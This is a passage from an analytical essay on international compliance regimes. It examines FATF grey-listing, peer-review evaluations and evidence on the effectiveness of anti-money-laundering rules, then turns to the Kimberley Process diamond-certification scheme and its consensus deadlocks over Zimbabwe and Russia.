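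The estimates vary too widely to show that grey-listing reliably does great economic damage. Most of the findings are consistent with a modest loss of inflows that is worse in countries that depend on foreign banks. But governments decide whether to legislate before they know how large the loss will be, so a finance minister who expects a loss of 7.6% of GDP will hurry to change the law even if the loss turns out to be 1%.

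None of these studies measures whether crime has fallen. Nershi (2024), in *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs*, notes that 96% of states comply or largely comply with FATF's recommendation to criminalize money laundering, while leaks and field experiments show that banks often fail to screen their customers. Morse says that countries with thorough laws on terrorist financing later suffered fewer and less deadly attacks, but adds that this is only a correlation, because such countries may also take other precautions.

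### What the United Nations added

In resolution 1617 of July 2005, the Security Council strongly urged all member states to implement FATF's standards. The General Assembly made a similar request in its counter-terrorism strategy, adopted by consensus in September 2006. After that, a government that objected to FATF's rules as the work of a club of rich countries had to explain why it had accepted them at the United Nations.

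These endorsements produced few strong laws on terrorist financing. Morse counted fewer than 10 countries with such a law in 2001 and about 20 in 2009. Many governments had legislated after resolution 1373, but their laws had large gaps. FATF began its new lists in February 2010, and by about 2015 more than 100 countries had a strong law.

The difference between listed and unlisted countries is even better evidence that compliance followed FATF's lists much more closely than the UN's endorsement. The UN resolutions applied equally to both groups, so if they had been the main cause, the two should have moved at a similar pace. Instead, Germany and Brazil, which FATF had not listed, took longer to adopt comprehensive laws than many poorer countries on the list.

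The United Nations still played a part. The 1999 convention and resolution 1373 had already established that terrorist financing should be a crime everywhere, so FATF could present its demands as help in meeting a duty states already had. Officials who wanted reform could also tell their parliaments that the United Nations had asked for it. There is no good way to measure how much this helped, but the lists would probably have met more resistance without it.

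The Council went further in resolution 2462 of March 2019. Besides repeating its non-binding call, it decided that all states must punish the funding of terrorists "even in the absence of a link to a specific terrorist act". FATF had used almost the same words in its recommendations since 2012. The Council had copied one FATF rule into binding law but not the rest, and later changes to FATF's text will not alter that duty. By 2019 most countries already had such a law because of FATF's lists, so the resolution mainly confirmed existing practice.

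The United Nations may have gained more from the relationship than FATF did. FATF's standards require countries to freeze the assets of people on the Security Council's sanctions lists "without delay". A country that fails to do this gets a poor rating from FATF's reviewers, which can help put it on the grey list. The Council has no comparable penalty for a government that is slow to carry out its sanctions.

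### Judged by rules they did not write

About 150 UN member states have no seat of their own in FATF, although it can list any of them. They accepted the standards when they joined a regional body, but many did so under pressure, and they had little or no say in the text. Morse's example was a country like Fiji, which might reasonably say it has little financial crime and more urgent uses for its officials' time.

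The first blacklist caused particular anger because FATF judged countries that had never agreed to its rules, and many members of the IMF and the World Bank objected. In 2002 the two organisations agreed to assess countries against FATF's standards for a trial year, and FATF agreed not to start a new round of listings during that time. The lists since 2010 are an improvement because they are based on reviews that each country has formally accepted.

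Critics also say that the results fall mainly on poorer countries. The 2025 commentary *Greylisted and Red Flags*, from Insight Threat Intel, counted only Bulgaria, Monaco and the British Virgin Islands as places in the Global North on the two lists. FATF removed Bulgaria and Monaco on 30 October 2026, together with Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Monaco had been on the grey list since June 2024, according to NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026). Yet Nershi reports that in field experiments, banks in wealthy countries were among the worst at screening customers.

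FATF answers that weak rules in one country endanger all the others, and that it applies the same technical standards to everyone. Some evidence supports the second claim. FATF grey-listed two of its full members, Turkey in 2021 and South Africa in 2023, and Morse counted at least eighteen official allies of the United States among the listed countries. FATF had earlier threatened to suspend Turkey's membership, and the Turkish parliament passed a law on terrorist financing in February 2013, days before the deadline.

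FATF has changed its procedures too. In October 2024 it said it would focus on countries with larger financial systems and give the least developed countries longer to improve before listing them. It expected this to halve the number of listed countries with little capacity to carry out reforms. Through its Guest Initiative, it also began inviting a few non-members to take part in its meetings in their own right, starting with Senegal and the Cayman Islands. FATF (2025) reported that more had since joined. These changes give non-members more of a hearing and make some listings fairer, but non-members still have no vote on the standards or on their own listing.

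FATF's members can also discipline one another, as they did after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. That June they excluded Russia from leadership and advisory roles, and on 24 February 2023 they suspended its membership, FATF's first suspension of a member. Russia must still follow the standards, and it remains a full member of the Eurasian regional body. Russia had been on FATF's first blacklist in 2000, before it became a member in 2003 and helped judge other countries.

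The United Nations could not have done the same. Russia kept its permanent seat and veto on the Security Council, so if FATF had depended on the Council to make its standards binding, Russia could have blocked any resolution that updated them. But FATF also has difficulty acting against a powerful country. Ukraine has repeatedly asked it to blacklist Russia, but its members, which include China and India, decide by consensus and have not agreed.

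## Checking compliance by peer review

In a peer review, experts from other states carry out a structured check of one state's laws and practice. FATF's lists depend on these reviews, because a country usually reaches the grey list through poor ratings in one. FATF calls them mutual evaluations, since the countries in its network take turns examining one another.

Peer review differs from three other ways of checking on a government. In self-reporting, the government describes its own record, as every UN member has done for the committee on resolution 1373. In inspection, a treaty gives inspectors the right to enter certain sites and measure what is there. They usually work for a permanent agency, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. In adjudication, a court or tribunal decides whether a state has broken the law. Peer reviewers start from the government's own account and then question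 it. They can't enter the country without its agreement, and a bad rating is not a ruling that the country has broken international law.

### How FATF evaluates a country

A mutual evaluation takes nearly a year and a half from the first papers to publication. Under the procedures FATF (2024) issued for the current round, the burden is on the country to show that it has the required laws and that its system works. If the country misses its deadlines, the assessors may finish the report with the information they have.

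The assessors are officials from other governments, usually a mix of lawyers, financial investigators and bank supervisors. They write the findings themselves, with support from FATF's secretariat. They must sign a confidentiality agreement and disclose any conflict of interest.

The assessors begin with a desk review. The country sends its laws and regulations about fifteen months before the final debate, and that deadline also determines which version of FATF's standards applies. The assessors compare the laws with the forty recommendations and send officials their questions. They also identify the country's main risks so they can spend more of their visit on those.

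The visit lasts about three weeks. The team interviews ministries, police, prosecutors and supervisors, and also banks and other businesses that have to follow the rules. The host government provides an office and must take measures against listening devices, since the assessors discuss their ratings there. The assessors ask for statistics and case examples, and judge whether these support what the government has told them. They don't search for dirty money themselves.

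The team then proposes 51 ratings. Forty are for technical compliance, meaning whether the country has the laws and institutions that each recommendation requires. Each of these is rated compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. The other eleven are for effectiveness, meaning whether the system gets the results it should, such as convicting launderers or confiscating their money. Each of these is rated high, substantial, moderate or low. FATF (2026) defines even a moderate rating as needing "major improvements".

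The country comments on the drafts, and reviewers from outside the team check them for quality and consistency. The report then goes to the plenary, the meeting of all FATF's members, which normally debates two or three reports at a time. Members can change ratings before they adopt the report, which leaves room for bargaining, and a delegation may be lenient toward a country that will later help judge its own. As a safeguard, adopted reports go through one more check before publication. For example, FATF adopted its reports on Belgium and Malaysia in October 2025 but held them until December for a global consistency review.

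### What changed in 2024

The round of evaluations that began in 2024 is meant to take six years, while earlier rounds took ten on average. A country's laws and its government's priorities can change completely in ten years, so many of the old ratings were out of date. At two or three reports per plenary and three plenaries a year, FATF should just manage to cover its own members in six years. The regional bodies review most other countries.

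According to FATF (2022), the order of reviews now depends on how old a country's last assessment is, how much risk it poses and how large its economy and financial sector are. Each report includes a short list of key recommended actions, which the country has three years to complete. If it doesn't complete them, it automatically faces further measures, which can include a public statement of concern.

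FATF also now gives one effectiveness rating for banks and other financial firms and another for lawyers, accountants, estate agents and similar businesses. Under the previous method, one rating covered the supervision of both groups and another covered how well the firms followed the rules, so strong results for banks could hide weak results for estate agents.

### Belgium's laws and Belgium's results

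Belgium was one of the first countries to go through the new process. Assessors visited in January and February 2025 and wrote a 309-page report. In *FATF Gives Belgium Mixed Review* (2025), ACAMS, an association of financial crime specialists, found that Belgium was compliant or largely compliant with 33 of the 40 recommendations. But Belgium's effectiveness was substantial on only two of the eleven outcomes and moderate on the other nine.

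The gap is easiest to see where a recommendation and an outcome deal with the same subject. These ratings are from FATF's *Belgium's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2025):

| Subject | Technical compliance | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating and prosecuting money laundering | Compliant (investigators' duties and powers) | Moderate |
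| Confiscating criminals' money | Largely compliant | Moderate |
| Supervising lawyers, diamond dealers and other non-financial businesses | Largely compliant | Moderate |
| Prosecuting terrorist financing | Compliant (the criminal offence) | Substantial |

Belgian investigators have all the powers FATF asks for, but too few staff and too little technology to use them well. Because of these shortages, Belgium prioritized laundering cases in which it could seize assets quickly and easily over complex ones. Its supervisors rarely inspected non-financial businesses, although they found high rates of non-compliance. Belgium has a register of who really owns companies but needs to do more to verify the entries.

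Belgium also fell short on some of the formal requirements. It was non-compliant on new technologies because no authority licensed or supervised cryptocurrency firms. It was only partially compliant on freezing terrorists' assets, which the Security Council had ordered every state to do in 2001. Belgium joined FATF in its first year, so unfamiliarity with the rules is unlikely to explain these failures.

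Countries with similar laws can get very different results. In the ratings that FATF had published by May 2026, Austria and Latvia each met 39 of the 40 recommendations, if "largely compliant" counts as meeting one. Latvia was rated high or substantial on ten outcomes, and Austria on three. Malaysia met all 40 recommendations but reached that level on only six outcomes. Among other problems, the Asia/Pacific Group said, Malaysia had trouble turning money-laundering investigations into prosecutions and convictions. The first seven countries in the new round together met 93% of the recommendations but only 56% of the outcomes. Most of the seven are fairly rich, so these figures aren't representative of the world.

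A country can also do better on outcomes than on the recommendations. The report on the United States came out on 1 December 2026. *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026) explains that the country met only 30 recommendations but was rated high or substantial on nine outcomes. It has capable investigators and strong bank supervision, which can achieve a lot without every law on FATF's list. It was rated low on the other two outcomes, which cover the ownership of companies and the supervision of lawyers, estate agents and other non-financial businesses.

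### Is it compliance for show?

FATF drew the same contrast for the whole world in April 2022. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Report on the state of effectiveness and compliance with the FATF standards* (2022), 76% of countries had satisfactorily implemented the forty recommendations, up from 36% in 2012. The 76% is presumably an average across the recommendations, because few countries meet all of them. FATF found much less progress in results, especially in large cross-border cases and in stopping criminals from hiding behind companies. Vixio's *More Work To Be Done, FATF Compliance Report Says* reports that 52% of countries had the necessary laws on company ownership, but 9% were getting the results.

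The political scientist J. C. Sharman had argued for years that much of this compliance was for show. In *The Money Laundry* (2011) he concluded that many developing countries had adopted the standard laws because of blacklisting, imitation and competition for a good reputation, despite little evidence that the laws worked. Passing a law takes little effort, and a reviewer can easily confirm it. A small country can copy another's statute and open a financial intelligence unit, the office that receives banks' reports of suspicious transactions, without ever convicting a launderer.

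Sharman also tested the rules himself. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), he, Michael Findley and Daniel Nielson posed as consultants who wanted to keep their ownership secret, and sent thousands of emails to firms that set up companies for clients in more than 180 countries. FATF's standards require such firms to establish who the real owner is. Nearly half of those that replied did not ask for proper proof of identity, and about a fifth asked for none. Firms in tax havens, which FATF and others had pressed hard, were stricter than firms in rich countries such as the United States.

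The separate effectiveness ratings, which FATF introduced in 2013, partly answer Sharman. Belgium's laws alone could not earn it good effectiveness ratings, and the low American rating on company ownership is consistent with the results of the email study. But the assessors depend heavily on information from the government they are judging. They also rate how well agencies do their work, which falls short of measuring crime.

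### Do the rules reduce crime?

The best-known criticism of the results is by Ronald Pol, a New Zealand researcher. In *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020), he estimated that the whole system affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances, and that businesses spend more than a hundred times as much on compliance as governments recover from criminals.

Other estimates of the recovered share are higher but still very small. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized or froze about 0.2% of the money laundered through the financial system. Europol, the European Union's police agency, found in 2016 that EU countries ultimately confiscated about 1.1% of criminal proceeds.

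All these percentages depend on a guess at how much criminals earn. Nobody can observe that total, and it changes greatly with what one counts, especially whether one includes tax evasion. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, but the system would still look ineffective under a much lower guess. If criminals earned only a tenth of what the UN office assumed, the share seized would still be about 2%.

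A better reply is that recovering money is only one of the aims. A bank's report may lead the police to a drug trafficker who goes to prison but has already spent everything he earned. Strict checks may also deter some people from crime because they would have no safe way to use the proceeds. Neither result raises the share of criminal money recovered. Pol's figure therefore shows that governments take very little money from criminals, but we can't use it to estimate how much crime there would be without the rules.

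Defenders of the system have little evidence that it prevents crime. In a 2018 article, *Can the AML system be evaluated without better data?*, Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday found that governments and international bodies had made minimal efforts to assess whether the system achieves its goals. FATF mostly evaluates whether a country is applying the policy well, and assumes that the policy works.

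A few findings are encouraging. Alberto Chong and Florencio López-de-Silanes compared more than 80 countries in *Money Laundering and Its Regulation* (2015) and found that those with tougher rules had less money laundering. But they had to use indirect measures of laundering, and well-governed countries probably have both better laws and less crime. The link Morse found between terrorist-financing laws and fewer attacks has the same weakness.

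*Drug Money and Bank Lending*, a study of Colombia by Pablo Slutzky, Mauricio Villamizar-Villegas and Tomas Williams, comes closer to showing cause and effect. Colombia tightened its rules for banks in 2008, and deposits then fell in the municipalities with the most drug trafficking. The rules apparently pushed some drug money out of the banks, though the traffickers may have kept it in cash. Honest small firms elsewhere also lost credit because the affected banks had less to lend.

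On this evidence, the rules make it harder to use banks for criminal money, at a high cost. Whether they reduce the crimes that produce the money is still unknown, more than 35 years after FATF began. Tracing how often a bank's report contributed to a conviction, or introducing a new rule in some regions before others, could provide better data. Governments have had little reason to collect such data, since their ratings don't depend on it.

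### Weaker reviews at the United Nations and in the diamond trade

Visits by CTED, the UN's counter-terrorism staff, are only partly peer review, because UN officials carry them out, joined by specialists from bodies such as Interpol. Unlike FATF's assessors, the visitors give no public ratings, so outsiders cannot easily compare countries.

Peer reviews under resolution 1540 are voluntary. Croatia and Poland held the first in 2013, when officials from each country examined how the other controlled weapons-related materials. A few other countries followed, including Chile and Colombia. The two governments choose each other and decide what to look at. This probably helps officials who do the same job talk frankly, and they can ask about things that the 1540 Committee's matrix does not show. But a country that neglects its export controls is unlikely to volunteer.

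The Kimberley Process has had a review system since 2003. A participant invites a team to see how it controls diamonds from the mine to the export office. The team includes officials from other governments and, unlike FATF's teams, people from industry and campaign groups. Outsiders who know the local trade can notice things that visiting officials would miss. If there are credible signs of serious violations, the participants can send a special review mission, but this too needs the country's consent. Under the scheme's founding document, the mission's report goes on a restricted part of the scheme's website, although some reports have become public.

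| System | Access | Publication | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FATF mutual evaluation | A duty of membership in FATF or a regional body | Full report with ratings | Three-year deadline; possible listing, to which banks may react |
| CTED visit | Host approves each visit | Host decides | Advice and help with finding assistance |
| Resolution 1540 peer review | Two or more states volunteer | The reviewed states decide | None |
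| Kimberley review visit | Host invites the team | Restricted by the founding rules; some reports public | Participants can suspend a country, if all agree |

FATF does better on all three counts, so the comparison alone can't show which one is most important. Two cases suggest that the consequence matters most.

In 2004 a Kimberley review team visited the Republic of Congo, which was exporting far more diamonds than it could account for. That July the other participants removed Congo from the scheme, cutting it off from legal diamond trade with them. Congo tightened its controls, and they readmitted it in 2007. The review was no more public than usual, but it led to a damaging penalty. Such penalties are rare in the scheme, as the long dispute over Zimbabwe's diamonds showed.

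The United States is close to the opposite case. FATF's assessors had full access, and in 2016 they publicly gave it a low rating on company ownership. The rating had some effect. Congress passed a law in 2021, partly to meet international standards, that required companies to report their real owners, and reporting began in 2024. But no penalty kept the reform in place. The government exempted American companies in March 2025, after receiving about 15 million reports from them. In August 2026, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, it made the exemption permanent and promised to delete what Americans had already reported.

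The difference in outcome isn't due only to the design of the reviews. Congo is a small country that needed access to the diamond market, while the United States is at the centre of the world's financial system. Publishing reviews still matters, because banks and campaigners can't act on a report they can't read, but it does much less where nobody is able or willing to penalise the country. FATF has now put the United States in enhanced follow-up, its stricter form of monitoring, which is separate from the grey list. Pycraft notes that the actions FATF wants within three years include ending the exemption for Americans who own foreign companies.

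## Endorsement and consensus in the Kimberley Process

Members of the Kimberley Process agree to trade rough diamonds only with one another, and only with a certificate that the diamonds have not financed a rebellion. The UN General Assembly and the Security Council both endorsed the scheme, but neither made it binding. It has 60 participants, representing 86 countries, according to IANS's *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and credibility* (2026). The participants decide by consensus and have never managed to update the definition of a conflict diamond they adopted in 2002.

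### From Kimberley to Interlaken

In the 1990s rebels in Angola and Sierra Leone paid for their wars partly with diamonds. The Security Council banned imports of the Angolan rebels' diamonds in June 1998. A UN panel found in March 2000 that the rebels had systematically evaded the sanctions, according to UNU-CPR's *Kimberley Process (2000–present)* (2026), a case study from the United Nations University. In July 2000 the Council also banned diamonds from Sierra Leone that the government had not certified.

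Southern African governments also wanted to protect their own mines. Customers in rich countries had begun to hear about "blood diamonds", and a boycott would have hurt peaceful producers too. Botswana's representative told the General Assembly that diamonds directly provided a third of the country's GDP (United Nations, *General Assembly Urges Finalization of International Certification Scheme for Rough Diamonds*, 2002). In May 2000 South Africa brought producing, trading and consuming countries together in the mining town of Kimberley.

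| Date | Step | State of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | First meeting in Kimberley | None |
| December 2000 | Assembly resolution 55/56 backs the idea of a certification scheme | None |
| March 2002 | Assembly resolution 56/263 urges participants to finish the scheme | Draft |
| November 2002 | Participants adopt the scheme at Interlaken, Switzerland | Final |
| January 2003 | The scheme starts; Council resolution 1459 supports it | In use |
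| April 2003 | Assembly resolution 57/302 supports it | In use |

UN support therefore came both before and after the participants wrote the rules. The Council, by contrast, endorsed FATF's recommendations after they were finished. In its first diamond resolution, *The role of diamonds in fuelling conflict* (2001), the UN General Assembly listed what a future scheme should contain, including national certificates, common minimum standards and respect for sovereignty, and asked the participants to report back within a year. Every UN member could object at that stage, and the resolution passed without a vote. But the participants worked out the details themselves, in six meetings during 2001 and more in 2002.

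UNU-CPR says the scheme went to the Assembly because the Council has no mandate to set universal trade rules. That was a natural view in 2000, before resolution 1373. But by January 2003 the Council had shown it was willing to impose general duties on every state. It could have ordered them all to require certificates, but it chose to "strongly support" the scheme instead.

### How a certificate works

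Suppose a company in Botswana sells a parcel of rough diamonds to a dealer in Antwerp. Botswana's export authority checks the parcel, seals it in a tamper-resistant container and issues a numbered certificate that is hard to forge. Belgian officials then check that the contents match the certificate, opening either every container or only those selected by risk analysis. They confirm receipt to Botswana. If a parcel has no valid certificate, they must detain it.

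These steps come from the scheme's founding document and from the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2368/2002* (2002), which applies the scheme in Europe. The founding document only says what participants "should" do. In *The Kimberley Process*, a law article written as the talks were ending, Price (2003) concluded from such wording that the scheme would be a political agreement or memorandum, not a treaty. The scheme gets its legal force from national laws. Some 80 countries had such laws, according to *A Guide to the Kimberley Process* (2015) by IMPACT, a Canadian campaign group that helped create the scheme.

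The European regulation also lets the European Commission change its list of participants when the Kimberley chair reports a change. If the participants remove a country, the Commission can close the European market to that country's diamonds without new legislation.

The certificate has several weaknesses. It covers a parcel rather than each stone, and a parcel may contain diamonds from several countries. It is also only as reliable as the exporting country's controls between the mine and the airport. A smuggler who carries rebel diamonds over a border and mixes them with local stones may get an honest official to certify them. Polished diamonds need no certificate, so the scheme stops at the cutting workshop.

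### The ban on trade with outsiders

Participants may not trade rough diamonds with non-participants. Without this rule, smugglers could send rebels' diamonds through any country that had not joined. But Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main treaty on trade in goods, forbids members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) from banning one another's products. Price named 37 WTO members that produced or traded rough diamonds and had not joined the Kimberley talks by early 2002, including the United Arab Emirates, Nigeria and Turkey. Any of them could have brought a WTO complaint against the ban.

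The treaty has exceptions for measures that protect human life or national security. Price thought the ban was lawful because it was a multilateral measure with UN support, not one country's protectionism. Governments didn't want to rely on that argument. WTO minutes record that Canada, Japan and Sierra Leone asked for a waiver, and in May 2003 the members granted one that let participants bar diamond trade with WTO members who had not joined. It applied from the start of 2003 to the end of 2006, IDEX Online reported. The members have since renewed it, and a WTO list (2020) shows one extension from July 2018 to the end of 2024.

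The U.S. Clean Diamond Trade Act of April 2003 was to take effect once the president certified that either a WTO waiver or a suitable Security Council decision under Chapter VII was in place. The Council had endorsed the scheme three months earlier, but that endorsement did not meet the condition because it was not binding.

### Why countries joined

About 40 countries were taking part in the talks in early 2002. By late January 2003, according to a Global Witness statement on ReliefWeb (2003), 64 governments had joined the scheme, and the ban on trade with outsiders was due to take effect on 1 February. Most of this growth came before the Council urged states to take part, so the Council can't have caused it. However, the Assembly had made the same request in March 2002, and by then traders also knew the ban was coming, so the dates alone don't show how much of the growth was due to the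 Assembly's request and how much to the expected ban.

The United Nations urged all its members to join the Kimberley Process, but more than 100 never did. UNU-CPR cites an estimate that the countries that joined account for over 99% of the world's trade in rough diamonds. A country with a diamond industry would have lost almost all its customers by staying out, because members are banned from trading with non-members. A country with no mines, dealers or cutting workshops loses nothing under that ban, and UN encouragement was evidently not enough to bring it in.

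Reputation mattered to some governments as well. Burkina Faso took part in the early talks although it neither mined nor traded diamonds. Its representative explained that reports had linked his country to the wars in Angola and Sierra Leone, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Urges States to Implement Measures to Weaken Link Between Diamond* (2000).

The ban was probably the main reason countries joined, though the United Nations helped. Without its endorsement, trade officials would have found it harder to approve a boycott that a few producers and their customers had invented on their own. The endorsement has also been useful for publicity. In a 2024 announcement the Kimberley Process called itself "UN-mandated", which is an exaggeration, since the General Assembly and the Security Council only encouraged it.

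### Three kinds of dilution

Dilution, or the weakening of a standard, can happen at different stages:

- Weakening at adoption: the negotiators soften the text to get everyone's agreement, as the sponsors of resolution 1540 did when they dropped the word "interdict" for China.
- Freezing: the text stays the same while the problem changes, because every revision needs everyone's agreement again.
- Lax application: the text is strict enough, but members don't apply it to one another.

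The definition of conflict diamonds helps distinguish endorsement from consensus. It covers rough diamonds that rebel movements or their allies use to finance conflict against legitimate governments. If a government's soldiers kill miners and the government sells the stones, the definition does not cover those stones.

The definition of conflict diamonds was weakened somewhat at adoption. In the General Assembly's debate of December 2000, France wanted the term to include diamonds from territory under foreign military occupation, with the eastern part of the Democratic Republic of the Congo in mind, where foreign armies were looting mines. The Assembly mentioned this problem in the preamble to its resolution but left it out of the definition. An early Kimberley Process working draft still had a second category of conflict diamonds after those that finance rebels, but the final text includes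 only the first.

But the limit to rebels was not the price of bringing in more countries. It was in the Assembly's first resolution, two years before Interlaken, and it suited the African producers who had started the talks. It also fitted the wars that everyone was trying to stop. (France's proposal would not have helped with today's main dispute either, since Russia mines its diamonds on its own territory.)

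Keeping the definition of conflict diamonds fixed has done much more damage. Rebel groups that fund themselves with diamonds are now rarer, so the definition applies to a shrinking part of the problem. Ellah Muchemwa, who directs the African Diamond Producers Association, made this point in JCK's *Kimberley Process Meeting Ends With "Everybody Frustrated"* (2025). The founding document can be changed only by consensus. If participants can't reach consensus, the chair is to hold consultations, and the document doesn't provide for a vote if those fail.

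The definition refers to "similar" resolutions that the Council or the Assembly may adopt in future, so the Assembly could try to get around the deadlock by describing conflict diamonds more broadly in a resolution passed by majority vote. This would be an aggressive reading, because the opening words of the definition would still limit it to rebels and their allies. The Assembly has in any case preferred consensus. In March 2020, with Russia chairing the Kimberley Process, it adopted its usual resolution by consensus and welcomed the "ongoing discussions" on the definition, as described in the World Diamond Council's *UN General Assembly Passes Resolution Endorsing Role of Kimberley Process as Peacekeeper* (2020). The World Diamond Council represents the industry in the scheme.

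### Zimbabwe and the campaigners who left

The best-known case of lax application is Marange, a diamond field in eastern Zimbabwe. Thousands of people went there to dig after diamonds were found in 2006. In late 2008 the army and police cleared the field by force, and Human Rights Watch reported that they had killed more than 200 people. No rebels were involved, so the stones were not conflict diamonds under the scheme's definition.

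The scheme still had grounds to act, because participants must also control their diamonds from the mine to the border. A review team visited Zimbabwe in mid-2009, found smuggling and military involvement in the mining, and recommended suspending the country. That November the participants agreed on a milder plan that let Zimbabwe export Marange stones only after an independent monitor had approved them. They then argued for two years about whether Zimbabwe had done enough. In June 2011 the chair, from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, announced that exports could resume, although the United States, the European Union and others said there was no consensus. The participants agreed in November to let named mines export.

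Global Witness left the scheme the following month. IMPACT followed in December 2017. Its paper from that month, *False Consumer Confidence in Diamonds* (2017), described a decline in the scheme's credibility. Both groups thought the certificate had come to reassure shoppers about diamonds they should not have trusted.

The campaigners could do little besides leave, because they attended as observers, who could speak and join review visits but could not block decisions. Their departure embarrassed the other members but did not change the rules or cause any country to lose access to the market. Other groups stayed and formed a civil society coalition, which argues for many of the same reforms from inside. Zimbabwe chaired the scheme in 2023.

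### The Central African Republic

Participants reached consensus much more easily when the facts fitted the definition of conflict diamonds. In March 2013 the Seleka, a coalition of rebel groups, overthrew the government of the Central African Republic, and within two months the participants had suspended the country's diamond exports. From 2015 they let it sell diamonds from approved areas in the west. They lifted the rest of the embargo in November 2024, according to *Kimberley Process lifts conflict diamonds embargo on the Central African Republic*, by the Belgian research institute IPIS.

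By then the definition no longer described the country's main problem well. The government had brought in Wagner, a Russian mercenary company, to fight the rebels, and in February 2023 the European Union imposed sanctions on Diamville, a local diamond trader that it linked to Wagner. The definition does not cover mercenaries who fight for a government, so the country could meet the scheme's requirements while a foreign armed group profited from its diamonds.

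### Russia, and two failed plenaries

Russia is the world's largest diamond producer. It mined 31.5 million carats in 2025, about 32% of world output by volume and 30% by value, according to the Kimberley data in EUalive's *EU criticises Kimberley Process paralysis over Russian diamonds after New Delhi plenary* (2026). Its main miner is the state-controlled company Alrosa. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Ukraine and several Western governments wanted to discuss whether diamond income was paying for the war. The Kimberley Process also requires consensus on its agenda, and Russia, Belarus and China were the participants most consistently identified as blocking the discussion.

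Russian diamonds still get valid certificates because the Russian government is not a rebel movement. The G7 countries have instead banned non-industrial Russian diamonds of more than half a carat from their own markets. Opponents of the Russian trade are therefore acting as a small group again.

The dispute over Russia then stopped an attempt to widen the definition. Before the annual plenary in Dubai in November 2025, African governments had agreed on new wording that would have covered violence by militias, mercenaries, criminal networks and private security companies, and named the protection of mining communities as one of the scheme's aims. The chair, Ahmed bin Sulayem of the United Arab Emirates, told delegates that thirty participants supported it. The EU, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia, Switzerland and Ukraine blocked it because it left out violence by governments.

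Both sides had reasonable arguments. African producers said that a reference to "state actors" would threaten their sovereignty and take the scheme beyond its purpose. EEAS's *Kimberley Process* (2025), a statement from the EU's diplomatic service, insisted that diamonds linked to systematic violence by states must also count as conflict diamonds. The civil society coalition agreed. An older industry proposal, reported by Rapaport, had also covered "public security forces", so the West did not invent the idea to use against Russia.

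But JCK quotes Hans Merket, a researcher in the coalition, who thought that the EU would never accept a new definition while Russian diamonds counted as conflict-free. If he is right, no wording that the African governments could accept would have satisfied the EU. The EU kept to its principle by refusing the African text, but its refusal left the narrower 2002 definition in force. The African text would have covered mercenaries such as Wagner's, at least as worded.

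In Dubai, the participants could not even agree on a chair for 2026. Israel had already blocked Qatar, Zimbabwe withdrew its offer, and South Africa objected to the United Arab Emirates chairing for another year. In *Closing Remarks by KP Chair* (bin Sulayem, 2025), the outgoing chair warned that consensus must not become an "alibi for paralysis". India later became chair.

The New Delhi plenary, from 30 November to 4 December 2026, again failed to agree on a new definition of conflict diamonds. Ukraine tried and failed to put the financing of armed conflict on the agenda. The World Diamond Council's president, Ronnie VanderLinden, had asked for "a decision on two words", but IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition* reports that he ended the week hoping Ghana, which chairs in 2027, would take up the question. For the fourth year running, the participants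 did not agree on a final statement. They adopted four administrative decisions, covering the secretariat's funding and budget, the choice of Armenia as a later chair, and who leads when there is no vice-chair.

### What the scheme has achieved

The scheme's supporters say it has cut conflict diamonds from 15% of the market in the 1990s to 1% today, a claim repeated in IDEX Online's *Sunk* (2025). The starting figure is doubtful. South Africa and Angola told the Assembly in December 2000 that the share was about 4%, while Nigeria cited a report from De Beers, the largest diamond company, that put diamonds from African war zones at 10 to 15%. Governments that sold diamonds had reason to prefer the low figure in 2000, whereas a high starting figure now makes the scheme look more effective.

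The fall also began before the scheme did. Sierra Leone's war ended in January 2002, and Angola's ended that spring, after government troops killed the rebel leader Jonas Savimbi. The scheme's first certificates came in January 2003, so they did not end those wars, though they may have helped to keep the peace by making it harder for new rebels to sell diamonds. The 1% figure also counts only diamonds that fund rebels, so a government could sell stones from a field like Marange without raising the figure.

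The routine work provides better evidence. The diamond trade is secretive, but governments now report how many carats their countries mine, import and export, so others can spot impossible figures. In 2026, 54 of the 60 participants submitted annual reports, and the monitoring group finished six reports on review visits. Such checks exposed the Republic of Congo's unexplained exports, and the country's removal in 2004 is still the scheme's clearest success.

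Congo was also an easy country to punish. It mined few diamonds, so removing it did almost no harm to the other participants, and the smuggled stones were taking business and tax revenue from its neighbours. Zimbabwe and Russia were harder to punish. Zimbabwe had a large new diamond field and allies in the region, and Russia has about a third of the world's supply.

### What causes the deadlock

Universality is the easiest explanation for the deadlock to test, and the evidence weighs against it. Russia, Zimbabwe, China and most of the Western governments that blocked the 2025 text were in the talks before the scheme existed. A club of the original 40 would have had nearly the same arguments. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control club of about that size, has run into a similar deadlock with Russia.

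The consensus rule explains more of the Kimberley Process's deadlock than endorsement does, but not all of it. A vote in Dubai would have carried the African definition by 30 participants to 6, counting the EU as one. It would not have settled the question of Russia in the EU's favour, because those 30 participants had backed a text that left governments out. Voting might not have led to Zimbabwe's suspension either, since several neighbours and important buyers had sided with Zimbabwe. FATF also decides by consensus, yet it has rewritten its standards several times and suspended Russia.

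So the members' own interests are probably the main cause, and consensus lets each of them act on those interests alone. Every government at Interlaken could gain from a rule against rebels, but a rule against violence by governments would give them a reason to investigate one another, and many of them own mines or tax them heavily. The Western participants have interests too. They had already banned most valuable Russian stones from their own markets, so they could hold out for the wider definition and lose little, while African producers needed a better reputation for diamonds as demand fell.

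Wide membership does make it harder to expel a participant. The ban on trade with outsiders works because nearly every producer and buyer is inside the scheme. If the participants expelled Russia, each of them would have to stop buying Russian rough diamonds, almost a third of the world's total, or break the rules itself. India would face that choice first because its workshops cut most of the world's stones.

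## Duties that states lack the means to carry out

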